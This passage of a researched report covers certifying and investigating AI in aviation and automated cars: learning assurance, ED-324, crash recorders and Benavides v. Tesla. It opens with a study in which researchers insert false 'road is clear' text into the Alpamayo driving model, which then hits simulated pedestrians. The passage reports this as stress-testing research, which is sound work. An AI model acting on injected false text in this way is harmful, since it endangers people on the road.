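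Alpamayo-1.5 behaved differently. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead when the road was empty, it travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. They then placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Even with the false text, it always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, and it stopped for every obstacle when the text was left out.

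The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits, which fits with the text's weaker influence in the tests on real scenes. The crashes also show a drawback of faithful reasons, since a model that acts on what it writes will also act on any mistakes in it.

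*Alpamayo-R1* claims that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour, made the model's reasons and actions 37% more consistent with each other. Neither group could test that claim on Alpamayo-R1, because both found that the released version lacked this training. Alpamayo-1.5 has had the training, and in the simulator its text influenced its path three to five times as much as in Alpamayo-R1. The training therefore probably helps, but it did not make the stated direction reliable.

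Better driving by a model is poor evidence that the reasons it gives have improved. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models with and without reinforcement learning. The paths often improved when the reasons did not, and sometimes when the reasons got worse. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested whether driving models could answer questions about causes in a road scene. Four of the 13 models did worse than random guessing, and a model's score had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of its paths.

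A computer could at least check that the text and the path agree while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this approach and how hard it is to compare phrases about the surroundings with a list of coordinates. Such a check could catch a car that accelerates after its model writes that it will stop. But the text and the path may also agree because the model chose the path in some other way and wrote a reason to match. The check would also miss the error in the trailer example, because "the road is clear, keep going" agrees with driving into the trailer.

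### Whether explanations help people catch errors

EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are key to making sure operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. Experiments support this only under certain conditions.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice while they judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which added to automation bias. With explanations, the person and AI together did no better than when the person saw only how confident the AI was.

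Showing people how a model works can also distract them. In a series of experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

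Professionals did not do much better with saliency maps. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI, and advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, the drop was 9.1 points, but this difference could have been due to chance. The maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the illness, which should have been a warning.

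Explanations are more useful when checking them is easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard and the explanation made an error easy to see. When checking an explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

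Drivers can check outlines drawn around detected objects more easily than written reasons. If the system misses a trailer, a driver looking at both the display and the road can notice the missing outline at a glance. To check a message such as "road clear", the driver still has to search the road for obstacles.

Short messages can help drivers in other ways. In a 2015 simulator study, Jeamin Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a car that sometimes braked automatically. Some heard what the car was doing, such as "Car is braking", some heard why, such as "Obstacle ahead", and some heard both. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason. Those who heard both messages drove most safely but found the experience more unpleasant, and those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. The car braked correctly in this study, so the results are little evidence of whether messages help drivers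 catch its errors.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that asking participants to decide first, or to wait for the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants least liked the designs that worked best. A flight crew considering a diversion could use such a procedure, but a driver approaching a trailer would not have time.

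### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

Her main objection is that an explanation produced afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which. The developer also has to check both the model and the explanation, because a strange explanation may come from a fault in either.

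She also disputes that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. In her best-known example, a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted whether someone would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. A judge can read the rules, notice that one is unfair or was applied using a wrong date of birth, and disregard the result.

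Readable models are difficult to build for cars and aircraft because their cameras produce pixels. Unlike a person's age, the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so people cannot write a short rule that recognises a trailer from pixels. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which tested how well programs recognised objects in photographs, a neural network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best competitor, which relied on features designed by people. Giving up that much accuracy for a readable model could cause more crashes than it prevented.

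Rudin replies that neural networks can be interpretable too. *This Looks Like That* (2019), which she wrote with colleagues, describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the wing or beak, with parts of its training images. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that the network's measure of similarity could differ from a person's judgement, and that ordinary image compression could change which parts it matched. A photograph of one bird is also much simpler than busy motorway traffic.

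The European Cockpit Association takes a position close to Rudin's and wants any AI system in aviation to be interpretable throughout its life. Designers can partly meet this demand by using a neural network only for perception and leaving the decision to a readable rule, such as braking when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. Reviewers could then check the whole rule, and investigators could see which measurements it had used. But the error in the trailer example occurs before the rule applies. If the network leaves the trailer off its list of obstacles, the car will not brake for it, even though the rule works as designed.

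## Tracing a trained model back to its requirements

Traceability lets reviewers check what developers required of a network, which data they used and how they tested the result, even when reviewers cannot follow how the network recognises a runway. Aircraft manufacturers have maintained traceability for conventional software for decades, but the industry has not finished a standard for trained models.

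### From requirement to test

The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C, the current version of the airborne software standard, in 2011. It normally calls for two levels of software requirement between the system requirement and the code. A simplified chain for the warning about landing with the wheels up looks like this:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
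| System requirement | Warn the crew if the aircraft is below 750 feet with its wheels up |
| High-level software requirement | Turn on the warning within half a second if the height is below 750 feet and any wheel is not locked down |
| Low-level software requirement | Compare the height with 750 and combine the result with the wheel signals |
| Code | if height < 750 and not wheels_locked: warning = on |
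| Tests | 749 feet, wheels up: warning. 750 feet, wheels up: none. 749 feet, wheels down: none |

The three tests show that the height and the wheels each change the result on their own. At assurance level A, engineers must show this for every condition in every decision in the code. At level B, their tests must make each decision come out both true and false, and at level C the tests must run every statement. Engineers also test equipment failures and invalid inputs (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*). This warning would therefore need a test in which the height sensor stops sending readings.

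If the manufacturer later raises the limit to 800 feet, an engineer can follow the links to the line of code that must change and the tests that need new values.

### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can write a high-level requirement for a network that finds runways and test the finished network against it, but they cannot supply the traceability links in between. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) locates this gap in the low-level design. The training program produces that design, so a reviewer has nothing to compare with a low-level requirement.

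The difficulty of tracing a trained model back to its requirements matters least at level D, where DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor measurements of how much code the tests have run. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a level D project by Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Collins built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the evidence it would provide. The evidence covered the network's design and operational design domain (ODD), its training data, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The network was only one part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax its demands for that reason.

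At level C and above, developers need something to replace the missing links.

### Learning assurance

EASA intends learning assurance to fill this gap with requirements for the data and for the trained model's performance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's process and the committee's draft standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, join two Vs into a W. The first V produces a trained model:

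1. Engineers write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", meaning the model or models and the processing of their input and output data.
2. They define its ODD as a set of parameters with ranges, such as distance and visibility.
3. They set requirements for the data, including its accuracy, origin, labelling and coverage of the ODD, then collect and check it.
4. They divide the data into three sets. The training set adjusts the parameters, the validation set helps them choose between candidate models, and they keep the test set for the final check.
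5. They train the model and verify its performance, its generalisation to new inputs and its robustness to disturbances.

In the second V, engineers put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. They follow DO-178C for the software and its hardware equivalent, DO-254.

The model's ODD can differ from the conditions in which the whole system operates. EASA expects the model's ODD to include sensor properties, such as the brightness of a camera image or blur caused by vibration. It may also cover a narrower range of weather if the model performs well enough only in that range.

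EASA's objectives describe what the applicant must show but not how to show it, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out. EASA therefore commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP, in which a consortium that included Airbus Protect looked for practical methods.

### A runway requirement, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a level C camera system that marks the runway on the pilots' display. It has this requirement, with invented figures: "By day, in visibility of at least 5 km, mark the runway from 4 km before its threshold, to within 0.3 degrees." At 4 km, an error of 0.3 degrees is about 21 metres to the side, so a mark aimed at the centre of a 45-metre-wide runway would still fall on it.

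The camera covers 40 degrees, and the engineers shrink each image to 512 pixels across to save computing. At 4 km, a 45-metre runway is then about eight pixels wide, and a 30-metre runway between five and six, so they limit the network to runways at least 45 metres wide. EASA calls this a derived requirement because it arose during development and does not come from a higher-level requirement. The engineers must report it to the people responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment, since the aircraft may also fly to airports with narrower runways.

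Next, the team decides that the data must cover two bands of visibility, three kinds of light and two runway surfaces. These make 12 combinations, and the team requires at least 50 test approaches in each. A reviewer finds only eight approaches to concrete runways in haze with a low sun, so the team collects more.

Simulated images could help fill such gaps. LARD, a set of runway images cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), consists largely of pictures generated from Google Earth. But the team would have to show that the simulated images are similar enough to those from its own camera.

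The team also keeps the airports in the test set out of the other two sets. Successive images from one approach are almost identical, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the network could score well by recognising a familiar airport. EASA expects the sets to be independent in this way, but may allow some shared data for less critical uses.

The network must miss the runway in fewer than 1% of approaches. To show this with 95% confidence, it can miss at most four of 1,000 test approaches. Version 1.0 misses four, so it passes. However, the overall result could hide a weakness in one condition. Finding the runway in all 50 approaches for one combination of conditions shows only that the network misses fewer than about 6% in those conditions.

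### Moving the model to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers that store numbers with many digits. The aircraft's computer may use 8-bit integers, which run only from −128 to 127, so developers have to scale and round the parameters. The order in which a computer adds decimal numbers can also slightly change the result.

The draft standard therefore calls for a precise description of the trained model, which the engineers then implement. They could repeat every earlier check on the aircraft's computer. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose setting a limit on how far the two versions may differ. In words, the simplest case is

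largest error on the aircraft ≤ largest error after training + largest difference between the two versions

When version 1.0 finds the runway, its largest error in the tests is 0.25 degrees. The requirement allows 0.3 degrees, so implementation may add up to 0.05. The largest difference the team measures between version 1.0 and the implemented version is 0.03 degrees, so the error on the aircraft is at most 0.28. This guarantee covers only the images on which the team compared the two versions. A tiny difference could also turn a borderline detection into a miss, so the team runs all 1,000 approaches again on the aircraft's computer.

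### When the model is retrained

After version 1.0 enters service, pilots report that it sometimes misses concrete runways in haze with a low sun. The team adds 300 such approaches to the training data and produces version 1.1.

| Record | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Set A | Set A plus 300 approaches |
| Parameters | File 1.0 | File 1.1 |
| Missed test approaches (limit: 4) | 4 | 6 |
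| Largest error after training (limit: 0.3°) | 0.25° | 0.26° |
| Largest difference on the aircraft's computer | 0.03° | Not tested |
| Decision | Approved | Rejected |

Version 1.1 detects the runways that the pilots complained about but misses others that version 1.0 detected. An engineer who changes a value from 750 feet to 800 can identify the affected tests, but retraining can alter every parameter, so the team cannot assume that any earlier result still holds. It has to check the new data, repeat the full test, compare the model with its implementation again, and determine whether the change affects the safety assessment.

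If the team keeps retraining until a version passes, that version may have passed by luck. A network that misses exactly 1% of approaches has about a 3% chance of missing four or fewer in 1,000. If the team tested ten such networks and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about one in four. The team should therefore record every attempt, including the failures. If it uses missed test approaches to improve the training data, it needs new test approaches for the next test.

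To trace a model back to its requirements, everyone must know which version they are discussing. Configuration control means identifying every version and approving every change. For a trained model, the record must include the data, training settings and software tools as well as the code. The team must also keep the parameter file itself, because training twice with the same data and settings can produce slightly different parameters. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, if the aircraft computer changes, the team must also analyze which checks to repeat, even if the model stays the same.

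A reviewer can use these records to establish that the training data lacked hazy approaches with a low sun, or that the aircraft was carrying an unapproved version of the network. The records do not show why the network missed a particular runway, so their value in a safety argument depends on how well the test approaches represent future flights. Operating records can help check this.

### An unfinished standard

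SAE International and EUROCAE formed the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 in 2019. The committee first examined whether existing standards suited machine learning, and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). An SAE ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's public consultation ran from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

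At that time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE does not expect the supporting information and example uses until June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

The first issue will cover only models up to level C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The committee has left information security and human factors to other documents. It plans a second issue on further techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

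Publication would not oblige authorities to accept the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would come too late to support the agency's rulemaking. The FAA objected more fundamentally that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

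The FAA's concern is reasonable, since the team in the runway example could follow every step and still produce version 1.1. But a good test result is hard to interpret without the process records. If the team had tried 50 models and reported only the best, or had tested on airports from the training set, the deployed model would look better than it was. An applicant needs both kinds of evidence, and the draft includes both model tests and process controls.

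### The automotive counterpart

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence*, for car makers in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. It supplements ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough.

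In the trailer example, engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 would start from the hazard that the car does not brake for an obstacle. They would then derive a measurable safety requirement for the network, such as a limit on how often it may miss a vehicle standing across the road at specified distances and in specified light.

The specification treats a data set as an engineered product with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. The engineers would consider how gaps and labelling errors in the data could lead to the hazard. They might find that their images show nearly all lorries from behind, and then require side views of white trailers against a bright sky.

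Finally, they would assemble an assurance argument, which links the claim that the risk is acceptable to the evidence for it. A reviewer could follow it from the hazard to the requirement, the trailer images and the test results. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no universal limit on missed trailers, so each manufacturer has to choose and justify its own, and these limits could differ widely.

### When AI writes the requirements, code and tests

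Engineers also use generative AI to produce the documents in the chain, which people can read and trace in the usual way, unlike a network's parameters. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 experienced practitioners. One, at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, said AI now generates 22% of the company's production code. That software does not fly an aircraft, but AI is also reaching certification work. In September 2026, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition was a tool to help engineers meet certification requirements, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

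DO-178C, an aviation software standard that predates generative AI, requires engineers to qualify a tool if they use it to replace or reduce a required step without checking its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. The companion standard DO-330 sets out how to do this at five levels of rigour. A code generator that could insert an error into level A software needs the highest level. A tool that can at worst fail to detect an error needs only the lowest, provided engineers do not use its results to skip other checks. EASA took the same approach to AI tools in September, saying that they may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

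Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a similar effect for cars. Engineers assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected, and how likely they are to prevent or catch the fault. If they are highly confident of preventing or catching it, the tool needs no qualification.

Qualifying a large language model would be difficult. Qualification under DO-330 applies to a defined version of a tool that meets stated requirements, but a model may give different code for the same request, and its supplier may change it without notice. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on development tools that use AI. Manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to leave the model unqualified and have people check everything it writes.

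If an AI produces 3,000 lines of code a day and a reviewer can carefully inspect 150 lines an hour, reviewing a day's output takes 20 hours. A team that has only eight hours a day for review must produce less code, add reviewers or read less carefully. Bosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it, though their own interviews did not measure this.

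Studies of ordinary software also raise concerns. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, arrived, the most experienced developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and found that those with an AI assistant generally wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither study involved certified aircraft or car software, whose reviewers follow stricter procedures, so it is uncertain how many errors would get past those reviewers.

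Complete trace links might not reveal the errors. Suppose an AI takes "below 750 feet" in the wheels-up example to mean height above sea level, and writes the software requirement, code and tests accordingly. Every link is in place and every test passes, but the warning never sounds at an airport 2,000 feet above sea level. A person who writes the tests from the original system requirement, without seeing the AI's version, is more likely to notice the mistake.

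Manufacturers can also measure how many errors their reviewers catch by planting known errors in the material. If reviewers find 45 of 60 planted errors, they have missed a quarter. They may miss a larger share of the AI's own mistakes if those are more plausible than the planted ones.

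## What is recorded in operation and who can read it

A system can pass every test and still behave badly in conditions the tests left out. Engineers and investigators use operating records to find out when this has happened. How much they can reconstruct depends on what triggered the recorder, what it saved and who holds the data.

The table compares four kinds of recorder. The event data recorder (EDR) is the crash recorder in most new cars, and the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records who or what was driving. Fleet logs are data that developers collect from their own vehicles.

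| | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | EDR | DSSAD under the 2026 UN rules | Fleet logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; they run throughout the flight | A sharp change of speed, or an airbag | A change in who is driving, a failure or a collision | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Contents | Flight path, controls and engines; cockpit sound | Speed, braking, seat belts, crash forces | Time-stamped events; vehicle motion, sensor information and images | Potentially everything, including the network's outputs |
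| Duration | 25 hours of data; 2 or 25 hours of sound | About 5 seconds before impact and a fraction of a second after | Images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after | Seconds to whole journeys |
| Crash survival | Intense fire and deep water | Standard crash tests | Fire resistance unresolved in February 2026 | Uploaded copies survive |
| Who can read it | Accident investigators; airlines for routine flight data | Anyone with the right tool and a legal right | Authorised parties, through a standard interface | The developer |

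### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder runs throughout the flight and does not need an accident to trigger it. It keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as height, speed, control positions and autopilot modes. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, their radio calls and background sounds, but many models keep only the last two hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the voice recorder recorded over the event because nobody stopped it soon enough after landing. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour voice recorders on American airliners by 2030.

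Flight recorders must withstand a fire at 1,100 °C for an hour and the pressure under 6,000 metres of water. After an accident, official investigators read them, and international rules restrict other uses of the recordings. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit sound to the public, but the agency can publish a transcript. Airlines also download data from ordinary flights to look for trends, such as a run of hard landings at one airport.

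Engineers designed these recorders before aircraft carried neural networks. If a runway-finding network mistook a taxiway for the runway, the flight data might show the aircraft drifting to one side and the pilot correcting it. An investigator would not have the camera image or the network's output unless the manufacturer had arranged to record them.

### Event data recorders in cars

An EDR continuously overwrites a few seconds of data in temporary memory and saves them only when something triggers it. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets the triggers:

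- a change of speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds
- the firing of an airbag or another restraint that works only once
- the activation of a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet

The recorder must have room for at least three events and must lock the data after an airbag fires so that a later event cannot overwrite it.

Event data recorders (EDRs) typically save the car's speed and braking twice a second for the five seconds before impact. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres between samples. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule extending the recording to 20 seconds, with ten samples a second. The rule was originally due to apply from September 2027.

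The speed threshold excludes many collisions with people. If an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h and carries the person along, then

speed lost = 40 × 75 / (1,800 + 75) = 1.6 km/h

This is far below 8 km/h, so the EDR would save nothing unless the car had a pedestrian-protection device that activated. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a report by the British transport research company TRL, gives this weakness as one reason automated vehicles need another recorder.

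Regulation 160 also leaves out sound, video, location, date and time. After the trailer crash, an investigator could see from the EDR that the car held its speed and that nobody braked, but not whether the cameras had a clear view of the trailer.

The regulation leaves national and regional rules to govern the tools for reading the data and who may use them. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to read it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations.

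### The recorder for automated driving

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) began as a simple log. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires it to record events such as switching the system on or off, a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version installed at the time.

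The 2026 UN rules add two kinds of detailed recording, which GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises. The recorder must log a time-stamped event when an automated feature is switched on or off, leaves its ODD or begins a fallback response. Around a trigger such as a collision, it must also store time-series data, meaning repeated measurements of the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. By January the negotiators had moved this guidance into the annexes of both regulations in the UN package, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

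GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April correction to the draft UN Regulation that made image recording mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also records a May amendment that proposed the same interval for the companion global technical regulation. The UN forum adopted the package in June, and the final text of Regulation 185 included amended recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The regulation is not yet in force.

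If the car in the trailer example had been a Level 3 car with this recorder, the log would show that the ADS was driving and had made no takeover request. The images would begin 194 metres before the trailer if the collision was the trigger. Chen and Hynd note that in Great Britain, proof that the ADS was in control would shift legal liability from the person in the seat to the company responsible for the system.

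Investigators should not need the manufacturer's permission to read the recorded data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, wherever the manufacturer stores it. Vehicles with manual controls must also show on their own screens when the automated driving feature was on or off, but access to the exact times is restricted for data protection. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data, and notes that the global technical regulation does not automatically change American law.

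In February 2026 the working group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), so a battery fire might destroy the record of the crash that caused it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also reports that in September Britain asked what a vehicle should record after it reaches a minimal risk condition, and offered three possible solutions for vehicles that leave their operational design domain (ODD) with no fallback user. Such a vehicle may spend an hour at the roadside, get remote help and drive off, and investigators may need a record of all of it.

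China already has a mandatory national standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers what the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) must record, how authorised people can read the data, information security and crash resistance. Manufacturers that sell automated cars in both China and Europe will therefore have to meet two sets of requirements for the same recorder.

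### What an investigator still cannot learn

Even a DSSAD that works perfectly answers only some of the questions an investigator would ask about the trailer crash.

| Question | EDR | DSSAD | Complete fleet log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car brake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the ADS driving? | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Was the trailer visible to the cameras? | No | Probably, from the images | Yes |
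| What did the network classify it as? | No | Only partly | Yes |
| Would the same software repeat the error? | No | No | Yes, by replaying the data |

A list of detected objects only partly explains a perception failure because it omits anything the network overlooked. An investigator who finds a trailer in the images but not in the list can tell that perception failed. The list would not show whether the network had scored "sky" at 0.51 and "vehicle" at 0.49, or had been certain of "sky".

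Engineers can replay the crash by feeding the original sensor data into the same software and checking whether it makes the same mistake. They also need the exact version of the software, its parameters, and any data the system had kept from earlier images. Once they can reproduce the error, they can change the trailer's colour or the lighting to find the cause, or apply explanation techniques to the stored images.

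Replaying a crash can mislead engineers if the record omits the software version. Suppose a car crashed while running version 1.0 of its neural network, then downloaded and installed version 1.1 that night. If engineers replay the crash with version 1.1 and the car brakes in the replay, they may wrongly conclude that the sensors or brakes were at fault.

End-to-end systems are harder to investigate because they may produce no separate list of objects. In a paper GlobalAutoRegs listed in October, Japan warned the UN working group that it can be hard to reproduce these systems' behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed first identifying the problems, then considering specific requirements and changes to the rules.

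### The cost of keeping more

Recording a network's outputs is cheap, but keeping its inputs is not. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 30 images a second with eight million pixels, and stores 1.5 bytes for each pixel:

8 cameras × 30 images × 8,000,000 pixels × 1.5 bytes = 2.9 gigabytes a second

An hour of driving would fill about ten terabytes, and the 14 seconds around a crash about 40 gigabytes. A list of 100 objects, at 100 bytes each and updated ten times a second, takes less than half a gigabyte an hour, and the software version takes a few bytes. The cost of storage is therefore a weak reason for a developer to leave out the object list or the software version.

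Compressing the video to a hundredth of its size would reduce it from 40 gigabytes to 0.4. A person could still see the trailer, but the compressed images would differ slightly from those the network received, and the difference may change a borderline classification. The car could instead keep raw images only from around the time of a trigger, but it would lose the images of errors that triggered nothing, such as a near miss with a pedestrian who jumped clear.

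Constantly recording data also wears out memory chips. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars in the United States because the memory chips used by their touchscreens could wear out and disable the reversing camera.

The stronger objection is privacy. Cameras on a car record the owner's home, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, most of whom never agreed to be recorded. In 2023 Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars with each other, including some taken in garages. In December 2024 journalists and security researchers revealed that a Volkswagen subsidiary had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including precise locations for more than half of them.

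These cases are a good argument against collecting everything centrally, but a weaker one against keeping 14 seconds of images in the car. A manufacturer can encrypt the file, overwrite it if there was no crash and limit who can open it. The same dispute is also unsettled in aviation, where the NTSB has long recommended cameras in airline cockpits. Pilots' unions have opposed them, fearing that recordings will leak or employers will use them for discipline.

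### Making tampering visible

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the record, especially if the company that stores it could be liable for the crash. The UN rules require protection against manipulation. A hash chain is one way to make changes detectable.

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from data so that changing the data almost certainly changes the number. In a hash chain, the program calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous entry's hash. In a toy version, each entry is a number made of the event's time in seconds followed by an event code. The program multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash.

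Someone later changes the recorded time of the takeover request from 900 seconds to 890, so that the driver appears to have had 17 seconds' warning of a crash instead of seven.

| Event | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 s: system switched on (1) | 6001 | 19 | 19 |
| 900 s: takeover request (2) | 9002, changed to 8902 | 219 | 119 |
| 907 s: collision (3) | 9073 | 296 | 293 |
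| 908 s: driver takes over (4) | 9084 | 80 | 50 |

If the forger changes only the time, the entry no longer matches its stored hash of 219. If the forger also replaces 219 with 119, the next entry fails to match, and so on to the end. But a forger with access to the whole file can recalculate every hash and produce a consistent chain ending in 50. An investigator can detect this only by comparing 50 with the original final hash, 80, from a copy that the forger could not reach. The car might send its latest hash to an insurer or a public authority after every journey, which would not reveal where the car had been.

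The toy formula has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find another set of entries that ends in 80. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, with 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

The chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the car recorded it. If a faulty sensor reported the wrong speed, the chain preserves the wrong speed. Entries made after the car last sent out a hash are also unprotected, and the most important entries come in the final seconds before a crash. The car should try to send a new hash immediately after a collision, though the crash may have destroyed its antenna.

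### Benavides v. Tesla

A more basic problem arises when the manufacturer says it has no record. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

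The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. The families' lawyers asked for the data, but Tesla said it could not find them. The lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Recovery was possible because deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Tesla later found the data on its own servers. It said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

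The families' lawyers used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles ahead without braking or warning McGee. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so was overriding the automatic speed control. The speed and pedal data in a conventional EDR could support Tesla's point about the accelerator, but could not show what the software had detected.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

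Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief in July opposing the punitive damages and what it considers an expansion of product liability. The attorneys general of the three states also want the verdict reversed, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. None of these arguments is mainly about the missing data, so the court may decide the case without addressing a manufacturer's duty to preserve such data.

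The families recovered the record because they had the computer, a lawsuit and a specialist. A standard interface like the one in the UN rules would make recovery depend less on the manufacturer, but those rules do not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot.

### How records become reports

Regulators cannot request crash data for every vehicle, so they rely on companies to report important incidents. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. A company must therefore report a crash even if the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, as the Uber operator in Tempe did 0.02 seconds before impact.

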